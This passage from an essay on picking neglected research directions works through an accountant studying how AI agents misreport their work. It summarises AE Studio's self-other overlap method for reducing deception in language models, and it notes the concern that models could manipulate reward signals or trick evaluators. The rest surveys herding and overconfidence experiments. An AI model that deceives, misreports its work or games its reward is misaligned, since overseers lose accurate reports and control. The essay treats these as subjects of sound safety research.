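Both directions would be pivots for the accountant, but the popular one would be the larger pivot because it would use less of what she knows. The penalty for pivoting is therefore a reason to prefer fraud records to the popular direction, and perhaps a reason to stay in accounting instead of choosing either. Her estimates of 6 and 3 units may already include the penalty, in which case she shouldn't subtract it again.

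How she defines the project matters more. She could write a problem statement like InnoCentive's: given an agent's report and the available records, find more of the false statements than a simple automated check does, without raising more false alarms. Her background would apply directly to that. If she asked how false reporting develops during training, she would have to learn reinforcement learning first and would lose most of her advantage. Working with her machine-learning colleague would help, but Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persists even in teams with new collaborators.

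The ability to connect two fields may also become more common, because developers train language models on the literature of both. The accountant can check whether her idea is still uncommon by asking several models how they would detect false reports by AI agents. If they all propose her method, her only remaining advantage could be skill in applying it.

### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio, a software and data-science consultancy, has tried this approach in alignment. It had already used its profits to enter brain-computer interfaces, a field where many people initially said it did not belong. It hired leading specialists and, by its own account, became a respected participant. In 2023, when it had about 150 staff, it announced that it would do the same in alignment by pursuing neglected approaches, particularly where its experience with neuroscience and brain-computer interfaces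 gave it a comparative advantage.

AE Studio published ten ideas, and about half of them draw directly on that experience, including studying how the brain produces empathy and cooperation, and using brain signals as feedback for training AI models. Others, such as lobbying the government to fund alignment research, do not. AE Studio acknowledged that other people knew far more about policy and said it was considering hiring someone with a policy background. Lobbying may still have been a good idea, but its neglect did not give AE Studio in particular a reason to pursue it.

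AE Studio supported its policy with a simple calculation. If there are 100 neglected approaches and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

This is a good argument for a field to explore widely, but a weaker one for a single organisation. For the ten ideas on AE Studio's list, the same assumptions give about a 10 percent chance that at least one works. The result also depends almost entirely on the assumed 1 percent chance of success for each idea, which AE Studio chose as an illustration. If the right figure were 0.01 percent, even 100 approaches would give only a 1 percent chance. AE Studio itself told a critic that some approaches are neglected for a good reason.

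AE Studio's work on self-other overlap grew out of studying empathy. The human brain represents the self and other people in partly overlapping ways, which AE Studio considers one of the mechanisms behind prosocial behavior. A model that deceives someone has to treat that person's beliefs differently from its own, so training it to have more similar internal representations of itself and others might make it deceive less.

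*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes how to make a model's internal activity more similar when it processes prompts about itself and about others. The researchers write pairs of prompts, one referring to the model and the other to someone else, and record the model's internal activity on each, A_self and A_other. They then use ordinary fine-tuning with an unusual objective, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a loss function, D(A_self, A_other), that measures how different the two are.

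They tried it on three language models, using a text scenario that gives a model an opportunity to deceive. They fine-tuned each model five times with different random seeds and tested each version on 250 examples. The fine-tuned models gave deceptive answers much less often. That is encouraging for such a simple method, but a model could learn to answer honestly in one kind of scenario without becoming more honest elsewhere. The overlap also can't be complete, because a useful assistant has to keep track of what it knows that the user doesn't.

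A critic of AE Studio's plans asked whether anyone could increase the overlap without also making models better at understanding people, which might make them better at manipulating people. AE Studio replied that it expected little such gain if language models and human brains work differently enough, though it was uncertain. But the more the two differ, the less reason there is to expect a mechanism from the brain to have the same effect in a language model.

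The project shows how quickly an advantage from another discipline can disappear. AE Studio's background in neuroscience helped it think of the idea, but the method uses no brain data or brain-computer interface. Fine-tuning all three models with all five seeds took about 65 minutes. Once the paper was published, any group that could fine-tune a model could repeat or extend the work.

Using brain signals to train AI models would be much harder to copy, because a rival would need the equipment, the volunteers and the skill to interpret the recordings. AE Studio said this would be practical only if the better feedback outweighed the cost of collecting it. The same critic thought the approach invited wireheading, in which a system learns to manipulate its reward signal instead of doing what people want. AE Studio agreed that a model could use brain signals to trick the person evaluating it,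 and said that current training methods already have this problem to a lesser extent.

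## How people misjudge their own information and ability

The accountant used her own judgment to estimate the likelihood ratio of 5 for her private evidence and the 6 units a year she expects to produce on fraud records. An error in either figure could change her decision. Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on how people weigh their own evidence against other people's and how well they know their own abilities. People make systematic mistakes in these experiments, though not always in their own favor.

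### Holding on to one's own evidence

Many of the experiments on information recreate the cascade model in a laboratory and pay participants for correctly guessing which of two possibilities is true. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 of these experiments. They included 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, according to a passage from the paper that Hanson quotes in *The Wisdom Of Others*.

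Someone who only wanted to guess correctly would abandon a private signal as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant abandoned it only when the odds against it exceeded about 2 to 1. When following other people was the better choice, participants won 53 percent of the money on offer, hardly more than they would have won by tossing a coin. If the accountant behaved like them, she might keep treating her direction as sound when the chance that it was sound was only 35 or 40 percent.

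Hanson points out that copying others makes a person look unsure of their own analysis, so a little stubbornness may help their reputation. That could affect researchers, whose colleagues are watching, but it doesn't explain much of the stubbornness in laboratory experiments that pay participants only for correct guesses.

The figure of 2 to 1 is probably too high. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object to how Weizsäcker determined when following others was the better choice. He counted how often each choice had turned out to be right in a given situation, but some situations came up only a few times, so the counts partly reflected luck. The participants knew how reliable the signals were and could reason from that.

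To show that this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who interpreted the available information correctly but sometimes chose the worse option by mistake. Even these players seemed too attached to their own signals by Weizsäcker's measure. The researchers then used the true reliability of the signals to reanalyse a dataset that shared about 95 percent of its content with his. In this analysis, the average person abandoned a signal once its chance of being wrong reached 61 percent, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. People followed others 60 percent of the time when that was the better choice, and earned 87 percent of what they would have earned by always choosing correctly. They earned 93 percent when they should have kept to their own signal.

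The reanalysis still rejects the idea that people weigh the two kinds of evidence correctly, but they lose much less from this mistake than it first seemed. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias towards people's own signals.

### When people give up too easily

Averages like these can hide opposite mistakes by people with strong and weak evidence. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave participants signals that were correct 57, 67 or 86 percent of the time (likelihood ratios of 1.33, 2 and 6). Participants could also see a series of guesses by other people, whose signals were all correct 67 percent of the time.

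As in the cascade model, even a long run of identical guesses contained little information, in this case no more than two of those middle signals. A participant with a strong signal should therefore always have followed it. But when the guesses against the signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average participant joined the majority. As a result, people with strong signals did worse than if they had never seen anyone else's guesses.

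People with weak signals made the opposite mistake. When a single earlier guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although they had 1.75 times as much to gain from following it.

The accountant could make both mistakes. The pattern in her files had a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, about the same as the weak signals, and she might be too attached to it. If she then found the pattern in transcripts of AI agents, her evidence would have a ratio of 5, close to the strong signals, but she might be tempted to drop the idea on noticing that nobody else was working on it. She can guard against both mistakes by writing down the ratio and doing the multiplication. General advice to be bolder or more humble would correct one mistake and make the other worse.

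March and Ziegelmeyer also found that roughly a third of people learned well from others, a third followed the crowd too much and a third trusted their own signals too much. The accountant can therefore learn little from the average about which way she tends to err.

### Discounting evidence that someone else collected

In the cascade experiments, people see what others chose but not why, so they may reasonably doubt that the others chose well. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this doubt by letting people learn the evidence itself. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, knowing it was between 4 and 16. Each participant drew 1, 5 or 9 balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and could also learn what a partner had drawn from the same urn. A partner's draw is exactly as informative as one's own, so it should change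 a guess by the same amount.

The first experiment involved 500 people in Chennai, India. In one round, each participant made both sets of draws alone. In another, a partner made the second set, and the two could talk face to face for as long as they liked before guessing privately. Both partners received the same payment, based on one of the pair's guesses picked at random, so neither gained by withholding information or ignoring the other. In a further round, the experimenter told each participant what the partner had drawn.

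The second experiment, also in Chennai, had 292 participants instead of the planned 800, because the COVID-19 pandemic ended it early. It included a round in which the partners sat side by side and watched each other draw. The third took place online with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain, who clicked a button to make their own draws from an animated urn.

| Experiment | How people learned of the partner's draws | How much less they responded to them than to their own |
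|---|---|---|
| First, Chennai | Talking to the partner | 54% |
| First, Chennai | Hearing them from the experimenter | 87% |
| Second, Chennai | Watching the partner draw | 41% |
| Third, online | Reading a summary on screen | 17% |
| Third, online | Watching an animation like that of their own draws | 19% |
| Third, online | The same animation, with no need to click for their own draws | 4%, too small to distinguish from zero |

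The exact percentages are uncertain. In the second experiment, people discounted their partner's draws by 87 percent after a conversation and by 58 percent after hearing them from the experimenter, so the two Chennai experiments had different results for which condition led to more discounting. But in every version people responded less to their partner's evidence than to their own, and raising the stakes did not reduce the discounting.

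Conlon and colleagues think people probably pay more attention to evidence they generate themselves. This would explain why online participants responded almost equally to their own draws and their partner's when they no longer had to click for their own. The difference was also much smaller online than in person, perhaps because clicking takes less effort than drawing from a real urn, or because the participants were different. Most people seem unaware that they respond less to their partner's draws. After the online experiment, 77 percent said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but even this group had responded 15 percent less to their partner's.

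In the first experiment, people gave about the right weight to their own first set of draws and much too little to what they learned from their partner. This suggests that the accountant should spend more time on other people's evidence rather than trust her own less. If she gave half weight to the fact that ten groups are not working on her direction, that would be the same as counting only five of them. With her private evidence included, she would then put the chance that her direction is sound at 42 percent instead of 29.

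The tasks in these experiments were very different from research. The participants were strangers guessing the contents of an urn, and none could have won more than about half a day's income in Chennai. Someone who has spent years collecting fraud files has put in far more effort than any participant and might be more attached to the result, but these studies didn't test that.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

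People can also be wrong about their own ability. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish three mistakes that are often lumped together. *Overestimation* is expecting to do better than one does, as the accountant would if she expected 6 units a year and produced 4. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as she would if she thought she would be among the best tenth of people studying misreporting and was only average. *Overprecision* is being too sure of an estimate, as she would be if she were nearly certain of producing between 5 and 7 units when anything from 1 to 8 was quite possible.

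The three don't always occur together. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, a paper on why so many new businesses fail, reports that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. They tend to make the opposite error when they compare themselves with others. For example, most people think they are better than average at driving but worse than average at juggling. Someone new to a difficult subject may therefore overestimate how much they will achieve and underestimate how well they will do relative to others.

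Surveys that seem to show overplacement are hard to interpret, because most people can rate themselves above average without any of them making a mistake in reasoning. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, give an example with equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 80, 40 and 0 percent. At first nobody knows which kind they are. After one period, 60 percent of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them has a 5 in 9 chance of being a good driver, so all of them can reasonably consider themselves better than average.

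They also show where reasonable optimism has to stop. Suppose a fraction y of a group each believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction x. These beliefs can all be reasonable only if

q × y ≤ x

If 70 percent of a field thought they had at least an even chance of being in its top 30 percent, they could not all be right, because at least 35 percent of the field would then be in the top 30 percent on average. But 60 percent could believe this without contradiction.

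In the 2008 draft, Benoît and colleagues used this limit to analyse 129 people's bets on their own quiz scores, and found no overconfidence. In the version published in 2015, they did find overplacement on easy quizzes. So overplacement seems to be real in some cases, but a survey in which most researchers call themselves above average doesn't prove it.

### Competing against others who also chose to enter

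Overplacement can lead people into contests they are likely to lose. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested this with a game for groups of 12 to 16 people. In each round, everyone started with $10 and decided whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, with more going to those ranked higher. Every other entrant lost $10. The entrants as a group therefore broke even if five more entered than the market had room for.

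Chance determined the ranking in half the rounds, and in the other half it depended on how well people did on puzzles or a trivia quiz, which they took only after making all their decisions. If people overrated their skill, more of them would enter when skill determined the ranking, and the entrants' total profit would fall. In some sessions, the invitation to the experiment had said that skill at sports and current-events trivia would affect earnings, so people who thought they were good at such trivia had a reason to sign up.

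*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the game with 59 men and 59 women in New Zealand, because six of the eight original sessions included only men. The table compares the entrants' average total profit in each round.

| Sessions | Ranking by chance | Ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, general invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
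| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, all sessions | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
| Danková and Servátka, general invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka, invitation mentioned skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |
| Danková and Servátka, all sessions | about $29 | about $26 |

In the original experiment, profits fell most among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Most participants predicted the number of entrants accurately, but they apparently forgot that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia. Camerer and Lovallo called this *reference group neglect*.

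The replication found no significant difference between ranking by chance and ranking by skill. Without the first two sessions, which were not directly comparable, the difference was about $4, with weak evidence that it was real. The invitation that mentioned skill led to less entry overall because the women who accepted it entered less often. This was sensible, since they also did worse on the sports quiz. A second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, found no effect of ranking by skill or of the invitation.

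An earlier draft, Danková and Servátka (2018), used the same 118 people and called the result a partial replication, so the two versions count as one test. The study is small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that the original finding depends on who takes part and what they compete at.

Other researchers have also objected to how Camerer and Lovallo interpreted their results. Benoît and colleagues point out that entrants in the sessions with a general invitation made money on average even when skill determined the ranking, so entering was not a mistake overall. Hogarth and Karelaia add that in a market with few places, more people may be right to enter when they have some idea of their skill than when they have none. Neither argument explains the loss of $13 a round among people who had volunteered for a test of skill and who, on average, would have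 been better off keeping their $10.

These people's situation is the closest to the accountant's. If AI misreporting became a popular subject, she would be competing with others who chose it because they also thought they had an edge, such as auditors, fraud investigators and people who already study AI deception. She could easily be better at the work than the average alignment researcher and still be ordinary in that group.

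### Staying out of hard contests

People sometimes compete too little. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, ran a similar entry game with easy and difficult quizzes. Participants were keen to enter when the quiz was easy and reluctant when it was hard, even though the difficulty affected their competitors too.

People know more about themselves than about their rivals, which is enough to produce this pattern. Someone who struggles with a question knows it immediately, but can only guess how much others are struggling. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a study of entrepreneurs and students that found the same "myopic self-focus", in which people thought a lot about their own strengths and very little about their competitors.

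The accountant may find machine learning so difficult that she ranks herself near the bottom of the people who might study AI misreporting. But most machine-learning researchers would find a fraud file just as baffling. If a direction requires two unrelated skills, nearly everyone will find half of it hard, and each person may assume that someone else is better prepared. As a result, many capable groups could avoid a sound direction.

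### Failure without overconfidence

In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, 81 percent gave their own business at least a 70 percent chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. Only 39 percent gave a typical business like theirs a 70 percent chance. Overconfidence seems the obvious explanation when many of these businesses fail.

Hogarth and Karelaia show that the failures would happen even if people were not overconfident. In their model, each person estimates their true skill. The estimates are right on average, but any one of them can be too high or too low. *Signal validity* is the correlation between people's estimates and their true skill. It is 1 if everyone knows their skill exactly and 0 if their estimates are uninformative. People enter a market if they expect to gain from it, after allowing for how unreliable their estimates are.

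Some people with little skill will overestimate it, start a business and fail, while some skilled people will underestimate their ability and never start one. Only the first group is visible, because businesses that were never started leave no record. People who start businesses will also seem overconfident as a group, since those who overestimate their ability are more likely to start one.

In one simulation, only the most skilled 16 percent of people could succeed. With a signal validity of 0.9, which is far better self-knowledge than most people could hope for, 8 percent of those who entered failed, and 10 percent of those who stayed out would have succeeded. In another simulation of the same market, with a signal validity of 0.5, 22 percent of entrants failed even though people underestimated their skill quite badly on average.

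Failed projects on neglected directions are therefore poor evidence that the people who chose them were arrogant. Making everyone more cautious would prevent some failures, but more people would miss directions they would have been good at. Making everyone bolder would do the reverse. Hogarth and Karelaia recommend improving signal validity because that reduces both kinds of mistake, and so they reject the idea that overconfidence is good for society. But their model leaves out what others learn by watching an entrant, so it doesn't refute Bernardo and Welch's argument that a few overconfident people can break up a herd.

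### Discounting one's own estimate

The same reasoning tells the accountant what to do with her estimate of 6 units. If estimates vary about as much from person to person as true outputs do, and both roughly follow a bell curve, then

expected output = average + signal validity × (own estimate − average)

Suppose people who try a researcher's direction produce an average of 2 units a year, with a standard deviation of 2, if the direction is sound. She estimates that she would produce 6, which is 4 above the average. With a signal validity of 0.5, she should keep half of that difference and expect 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 units.

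She would produce 3 units in the popular direction, so this raises the chance of soundness she needs before leaving it from 50 percent (3/6) at 6 units to 75 percent (3/4) at 4 units. The table shows how much the answer depends on signal validity.

| Signal validity | Units she should expect if the direction is sound | Chance of soundness needed to match 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 60% |
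| 0.5 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | Impossible |

None of the chances she worked out earlier reaches 75 percent, even with fairly strong private evidence and no idle groups. To go ahead, she would need better evidence, or a popular direction so crowded that her work there added little. If others would have produced half of her work in the popular direction without her, the required chance would be 1.5/4, or 38 percent. With her evidence and five idle groups, the chance was 42 percent, so she could go ahead.

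With these figures and an expected output of 4 units, she has about a 12 percent chance of producing the 6 units she hoped for, and about a 28 percent chance of producing fewer than 3 even if the direction is sound. Someone who would also produce 3 units in the popular direction, but who estimates only 2 on fraud records, would be right to stay away from fraud records, but has a 28 percent chance of being able to produce more than 3 there. Both people decide reasonably, but she may become one of the model's failed entrants, and the other person may become one of its missed opportunities.

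The result also depends on whom she compares herself with. She can check that she has the files, so she could reasonably use the average for people with files like hers. If they produced 4 units on average, she should expect 5, and the bar would be 60 percent. She should not choose such a favorable group based on qualities, such as talent, that she only believes she has.

Her figure of 3 units for the popular direction is also an estimate, and adjustment could raise or lower it. With the same signal validity, it would fall to 2.5 if people like her averaged 2 units there, putting the bar for fraud records at 63 percent. If they averaged 4, it would rise to 3.5 and the bar would be 88 percent. She probably knows more about the popular direction, since many people have tried it and can tell her what newcomers usually achieve, so this figure may need less adjustment.

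Signal validity is hard to know. Hogarth and Karelaia suspect that people judge their own ability fairly well on tasks they have done several times, and much less well when they have to rank themselves against others. The accountant's signal validity is probably high for reading a fraud file and low for designing an experiment on AI agents, so she could apply a different discount to each part of the project.

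### Picking the best-looking of many ideas

So far the discount applies only to her estimate of how good she is compared with other people. She could also be wrong about how productive the direction is for anyone who works on it, and this is more likely if she chose it from a long list.

People who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to be disappointed by the result, a problem Smith and Winkler (2006) called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose a researcher considers ten directions, each of which would really bring her 2 units a year. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the direction with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 3.5 units, but the direction will bring her only 2, because she tends to pick whichever one she overestimated most. With fifty directions, the highest estimate would average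 about 4.2.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average before choosing, and moving it further if the estimates are less reliable. Suppose that after the discount for ability, her estimates for ten directions average 2 units, and that error accounts for a quarter of the variance among them. She should then move each estimate a quarter of the way towards 2. The 4 units for fraud records would become 3.5, and that direction would need an 86 percent chance of being sound instead of 75 percent.

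The size of this discount does not depend on how many ideas she considered, but ignoring it does more harm when the list is long, because the top estimate is then more likely to be far too high. Long lists are now easy to make, since a language model can generate fifty research directions in a few minutes. If she thought of fraud records only because she had the files, and never compared a list of ideas, there is less reason to suspect that she picked the idea she overestimated most.

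She should avoid discounting for the same error twice. If the signal validity of 0.5 already allowed for mistakes about both the direction and her own ability, she should stop at 4 units. But if she chose fraud records partly because the direction seemed likely to be sound, her estimate of that likelihood may need a similar correction.

A funder who reads a hundred proposals has the same problem on a larger scale. The proposal that looks most promising is likely to be one that the applicant or the reviewers overrated, even if everyone was honest.

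### What researchers believe about their own productivity

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, studied 4,003 professors who do research at major American universities. They asked the professors about trade-offs instead of asking how good they were. Each professor said how much salary they would give up for an extra $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years, or to be free of administrative work, and how much more salary they would want for taking on 20 more hours of duties a month.

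Bertolotti and colleagues asked professors how much salary they would give up for research funding or for less administrative work. The median professor would give up about 10 cents for each dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Using a model of how researchers value money, free time and results, they inferred from such answers what each professor believed about their own productivity. If two professors have the same tastes and circumstances, the one who would give up more salary for the same funding must expect to achieve more with it.

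After adjusting for field and many personal characteristics, Bertolotti and colleagues found that the productivity professors believed they had was about 30 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. In studies of manufacturing firms, the corresponding ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that total scientific output might rise by about 160 percent if funding and duties went to the researchers who could use them best.

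Both results depend on the professors being right about themselves. The model assumes that they have *rational expectations* (beliefs with no systematic error), and it includes no measure of what they went on to produce. A professor who overrates their own ability would therefore look the same in the model as one who is more productive. The trade-offs were also hypothetical, so nobody lost any salary by giving an optimistic answer. A professor might also pay more for funding because they care more about research, which the model can only partly separate from being better at it. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their figures as plausible upper limits.

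There is some evidence that the beliefs are partly right. Professors who seemed to think they were more productive had published more and been cited more. But past success can make people confident whether or not it came from ability, and well-funded researchers find it easier to publish.

The discount for signal validity gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the correlation between believed and true productivity is 0.5, with both measured on a logarithmic scale and equally spread out, then researchers whose beliefs differ 30-fold would typically differ in true productivity by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A funder would still care about a difference that large, but would gain much less from giving more money to the most confident researchers than their beliefs suggest.

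A funder can't easily avoid the problem by relying on applicants' records instead. Rank, age, past output and similar characteristics did very little to explain which professors had too much or too little funding according to the model, so some of what researchers know about themselves may be real private information. If the accountant offered to take a large pay cut to study fraud records, the funder would have good reason to think she believed in the project, but would still need to discount her estimate of what it would produce.

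## Testing a claimed edge before committing

The accountant thinks fraud records are a promising way to study how AI agents misreport their work, and most alignment researchers would probably disagree. Advocates of *epistemic modesty* hold that anyone who disagrees with equally capable people should move towards their view. Yudkowsky, who criticises modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, thinks a person should instead judge how competent the other side is on the specific question, and then check the results.

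### The case for moving towards other people's views

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person. In its example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice thinks 40 percent. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favor either of them and would say 60 percent. Adam has no better reason than the outsider to favor himself, so he should say 60 percent too. His own reasons don't justify a higher number, because he already used them to reach 80 percent and would be counting them twice.

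Modesty can require people to doubt their own judgment even if nobody has objected. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen, 2026) repeats the philosopher Adam Elga's example of someone who does a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learns that the air has too little oxygen for clear thinking. People in that state feel perfectly clear-headed, so the person should become much less confident in the answer, however sure they feel.

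Much of this debate draws on a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same *priors* (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) and their *posteriors* for some event (their probabilities after seeing evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. *Common knowledge* means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other have common knowledge of them.

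The proof starts with all the situations in which it would be common knowledge that the first person's probability is q₁ and the second person's is q₂. The first person's information divides these situations into groups. The event has probability q₁ within each group, so it also has probability q₁ across all of them. The same argument with the second person's information gives q₂. Because the two people share a prior, the event has only one probability across these situations, so q₁ = q₂.

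Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely at first. One person tosses it once and gets heads, so they put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

They would also start at 2/3 and 1/3 if each had made four tosses and one had seen three heads and the other three tails. If neither knew how many tosses the other had made, they might not agree immediately, but the theorem implies that they would if they kept exchanging revised figures. Someone who has seen three heads and a tail should move from 67 percent to 57 percent if the other person saw a single tail, but to 50 percent if the other person saw three tails and a head. The accountant should therefore ask what a sceptic's probability is based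 on. A researcher who gives her direction a 10 percent chance may have studied something similar for years or thought about it for a minute.

Agreement doesn't require an absurdly long conversation either. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two people with the same prior can get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to

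1 / (δε²)

at most, however much each of them knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends such results to agents who have no shared prior and are not perfect Bayesian reasoners.

The shared prior is the most doubtful assumption in Aumann's theorem. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, report that similar results hold for people who are not quite certain of each other's opinions, or who have biases that they try to correct. But two people who start from different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson think that much everyday disagreement comes from each person's prior belief that they reason better than others, and point out that people disapprove of such priors in anyone else.

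The theorem doesn't require the accountant to give up her view before anyone else has seen her evidence. But if she and a capable sceptic still disagree after a frank exchange, either they started from different priors or at least one of them has made a mistake, and she shouldn't assume the mistake is the sceptic's.

### The case for judging competence each time

Yudkowsky accepts that ideal reasoners with the same priors would agree. He points out that they would agree because each followed the evidence, including the other's opinion, and not because they were trying to agree. Real people differ in competence, and often have some evidence of who is more competent at what.

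He gives two examples from medicine. In one, his girlfriend had a headache and saw blobs of color on one side. He feared brain damage and was alarmed that the emergency room made her wait. She was having her first migraine, which he expects the nurses had recognised. In the other, a dermatologist treated his dandruff as eczema, without success. Eight years later, he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, and largely got rid of his with an imported antifungal shampoo. He concluded that doctors' competence relative to his own searching varies so much that he should check each time.

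He also objects that strict modesty throws away information. Many dreamers believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, someone who considered only that figure would have to accept a one-third chance of being asleep, even while awake. But an awake person has evidence that a dreamer lacks. Similarly, most people who think they have powerful private evidence may be wrong, but the accountant can examine her own evidence instead of judging it only by how often such people are wrong.

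A modest person may even have reason to doubt modesty, because many philosophers reject it. Christensen argues that someone can rationally keep forming modest beliefs while doubting that modesty is correct. Lewis makes an exception for the question of modesty itself, though he admits the exception is inelegant. The difficulty matters for the theory, but it hardly affects what the accountant should do.

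The track record of dissenters matters more to her. When people cite outsiders who were vindicated, Lewis replies that more outsiders were simply wrong. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that even the people with the best reputations for unpopular views are right more often than chance but less than half the time. Yudkowsky's expectations are also fairly low. He thinks a typical person will get at most two chances in a lifetime to improve substantially on what civilisation knows by putting years into the attempt.

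The two sides give the accountant similar practical advice. The symmetry between Adam and Beatrice holds only if they have the same evidence, and alignment researchers haven't seen the accountant's. Lewis says someone with private evidence should predict what the experts would think if they saw it, allow for people's tendency to overrate their own evidence, and then show the experts the evidence. Yudkowsky would also have her run a test. They would mainly disagree about what she should believe in the meantime. She can keep track of both answers by using Lewis's distinction between what a person believes "by my lights" and what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views. She could think her direction will probably fail and still find it worth a month's work.

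### Naming the edge and counting who else has it

She can test her edge in several ways before spending that month, starting with the quickest. With two idle groups and her private evidence, she puts the chance that the direction is sound at 50 percent. By the calculation below, a good one-month pilot is worth running only if that chance is at least 36 percent, so she should stop if the tests bring her estimate below that.

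Someone who claims an edge should first state in one sentence what she has and what it lets her do. "I understand deception better than machine-learning researchers do" fails because thousands of people could say it and it doesn't lead to any particular study. "I have 60 closed cases that show which second record exposed each false report, so I can build realistic tests this month, while a rival would first need two months to collect files" is much better. This edge is only that she can do the work faster. If she also thinks the direction is more promising than others believe, she should state that in a separate sentence.

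Cowen and Hanson's point about self-favoring priors suggests that she check this sentence by imagining it in an application from a retired detective or a divorce lawyer with files of their own. If she would reject their claim, she needs to say what makes hers different.

Next she should count the groups that have the same edge or could soon get it. She had assumed that two other groups could have tried the idea. If she finds that three accounting firms and five university fraud centres also hold similar files and have people working on AI, the number rises to ten, and the chance that her direction is sound falls from 50 percent to 29 percent. With her figures, the chance is 36 percent if seven groups could have tried the idea but didn't, and 34 percent if there are eight, so the test fails at eight. She should also ask how long each group would need to start, since that limits how long her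 edge will last.

### Finding earlier attempts and the evidence for this one

She should then look for people who have tried something similar and ask them what they did, why they stopped and who else they know of. Published papers are not enough. Lewis warns that experts may already know about a piece of supposedly new evidence but think it too weak to discuss, and she would learn that only by talking to them.

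Suppose she finds that a competent group tried using fraud cases and gave up. If such a group would succeed 60 percent of the time when the direction is sound, and appear to succeed 5 percent of the time when it is unsound, the group's failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. That lowers her estimate from 50 percent to 30 percent, and the direction fails the test. But the failure is much weaker evidence if the obstacle that stopped the group has since gone, or if her edge would remove it.

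She should also ask what led her to this direction. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout (2022) argues that a person needs evidence even to single out a research direction for serious consideration, because many directions seem interesting but have no real connection to the problem. For example, it may seem plausible that working out how to build an AI that maximises the number of diamonds in the world would make alignment easier. That problem may have no neat solution, but some people do care about diamonds, so there must be something to learn from how they came to care. TurnTrout credits Quintin Pope with this approach of starting from how humans handle a problem.

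The accountant's direction partly passes this test. AI agents do misreport their work, and fraud examiners do catch people who misreport theirs, but the connection between the two is less certain. Suppose only one in a thousand ways of applying some profession's records to AI is sound. She would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach the 20 percent chance she started from. If her only reason for choosing fraud records is that she owns some, she fails the test and should replace the 20 percent with a much lower figure before doing any other calculations.

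### Asking an informed sceptic

The accountant is now ready to show her evidence to someone who knows the field and doubts the idea. Before seeing anything private, the sceptic should give a probability that the direction is sound and explain what it is based on. The accountant should write down what she expects the sceptic to say after seeing the evidence.

The accountant can test her own estimate by forecasting where a fair-minded sceptic will end up. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 percent chance of existing by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90 percent. If they were ideal reasoners with the same prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average. He might know something that takes him to 85 or 95, but she shouldn't be able to predict that he will end up below her. If the accountant is at 50 percent and expects the sceptic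 to stop at 25, she already suspects that her own figure is too high or that she and the sceptic started from different priors.

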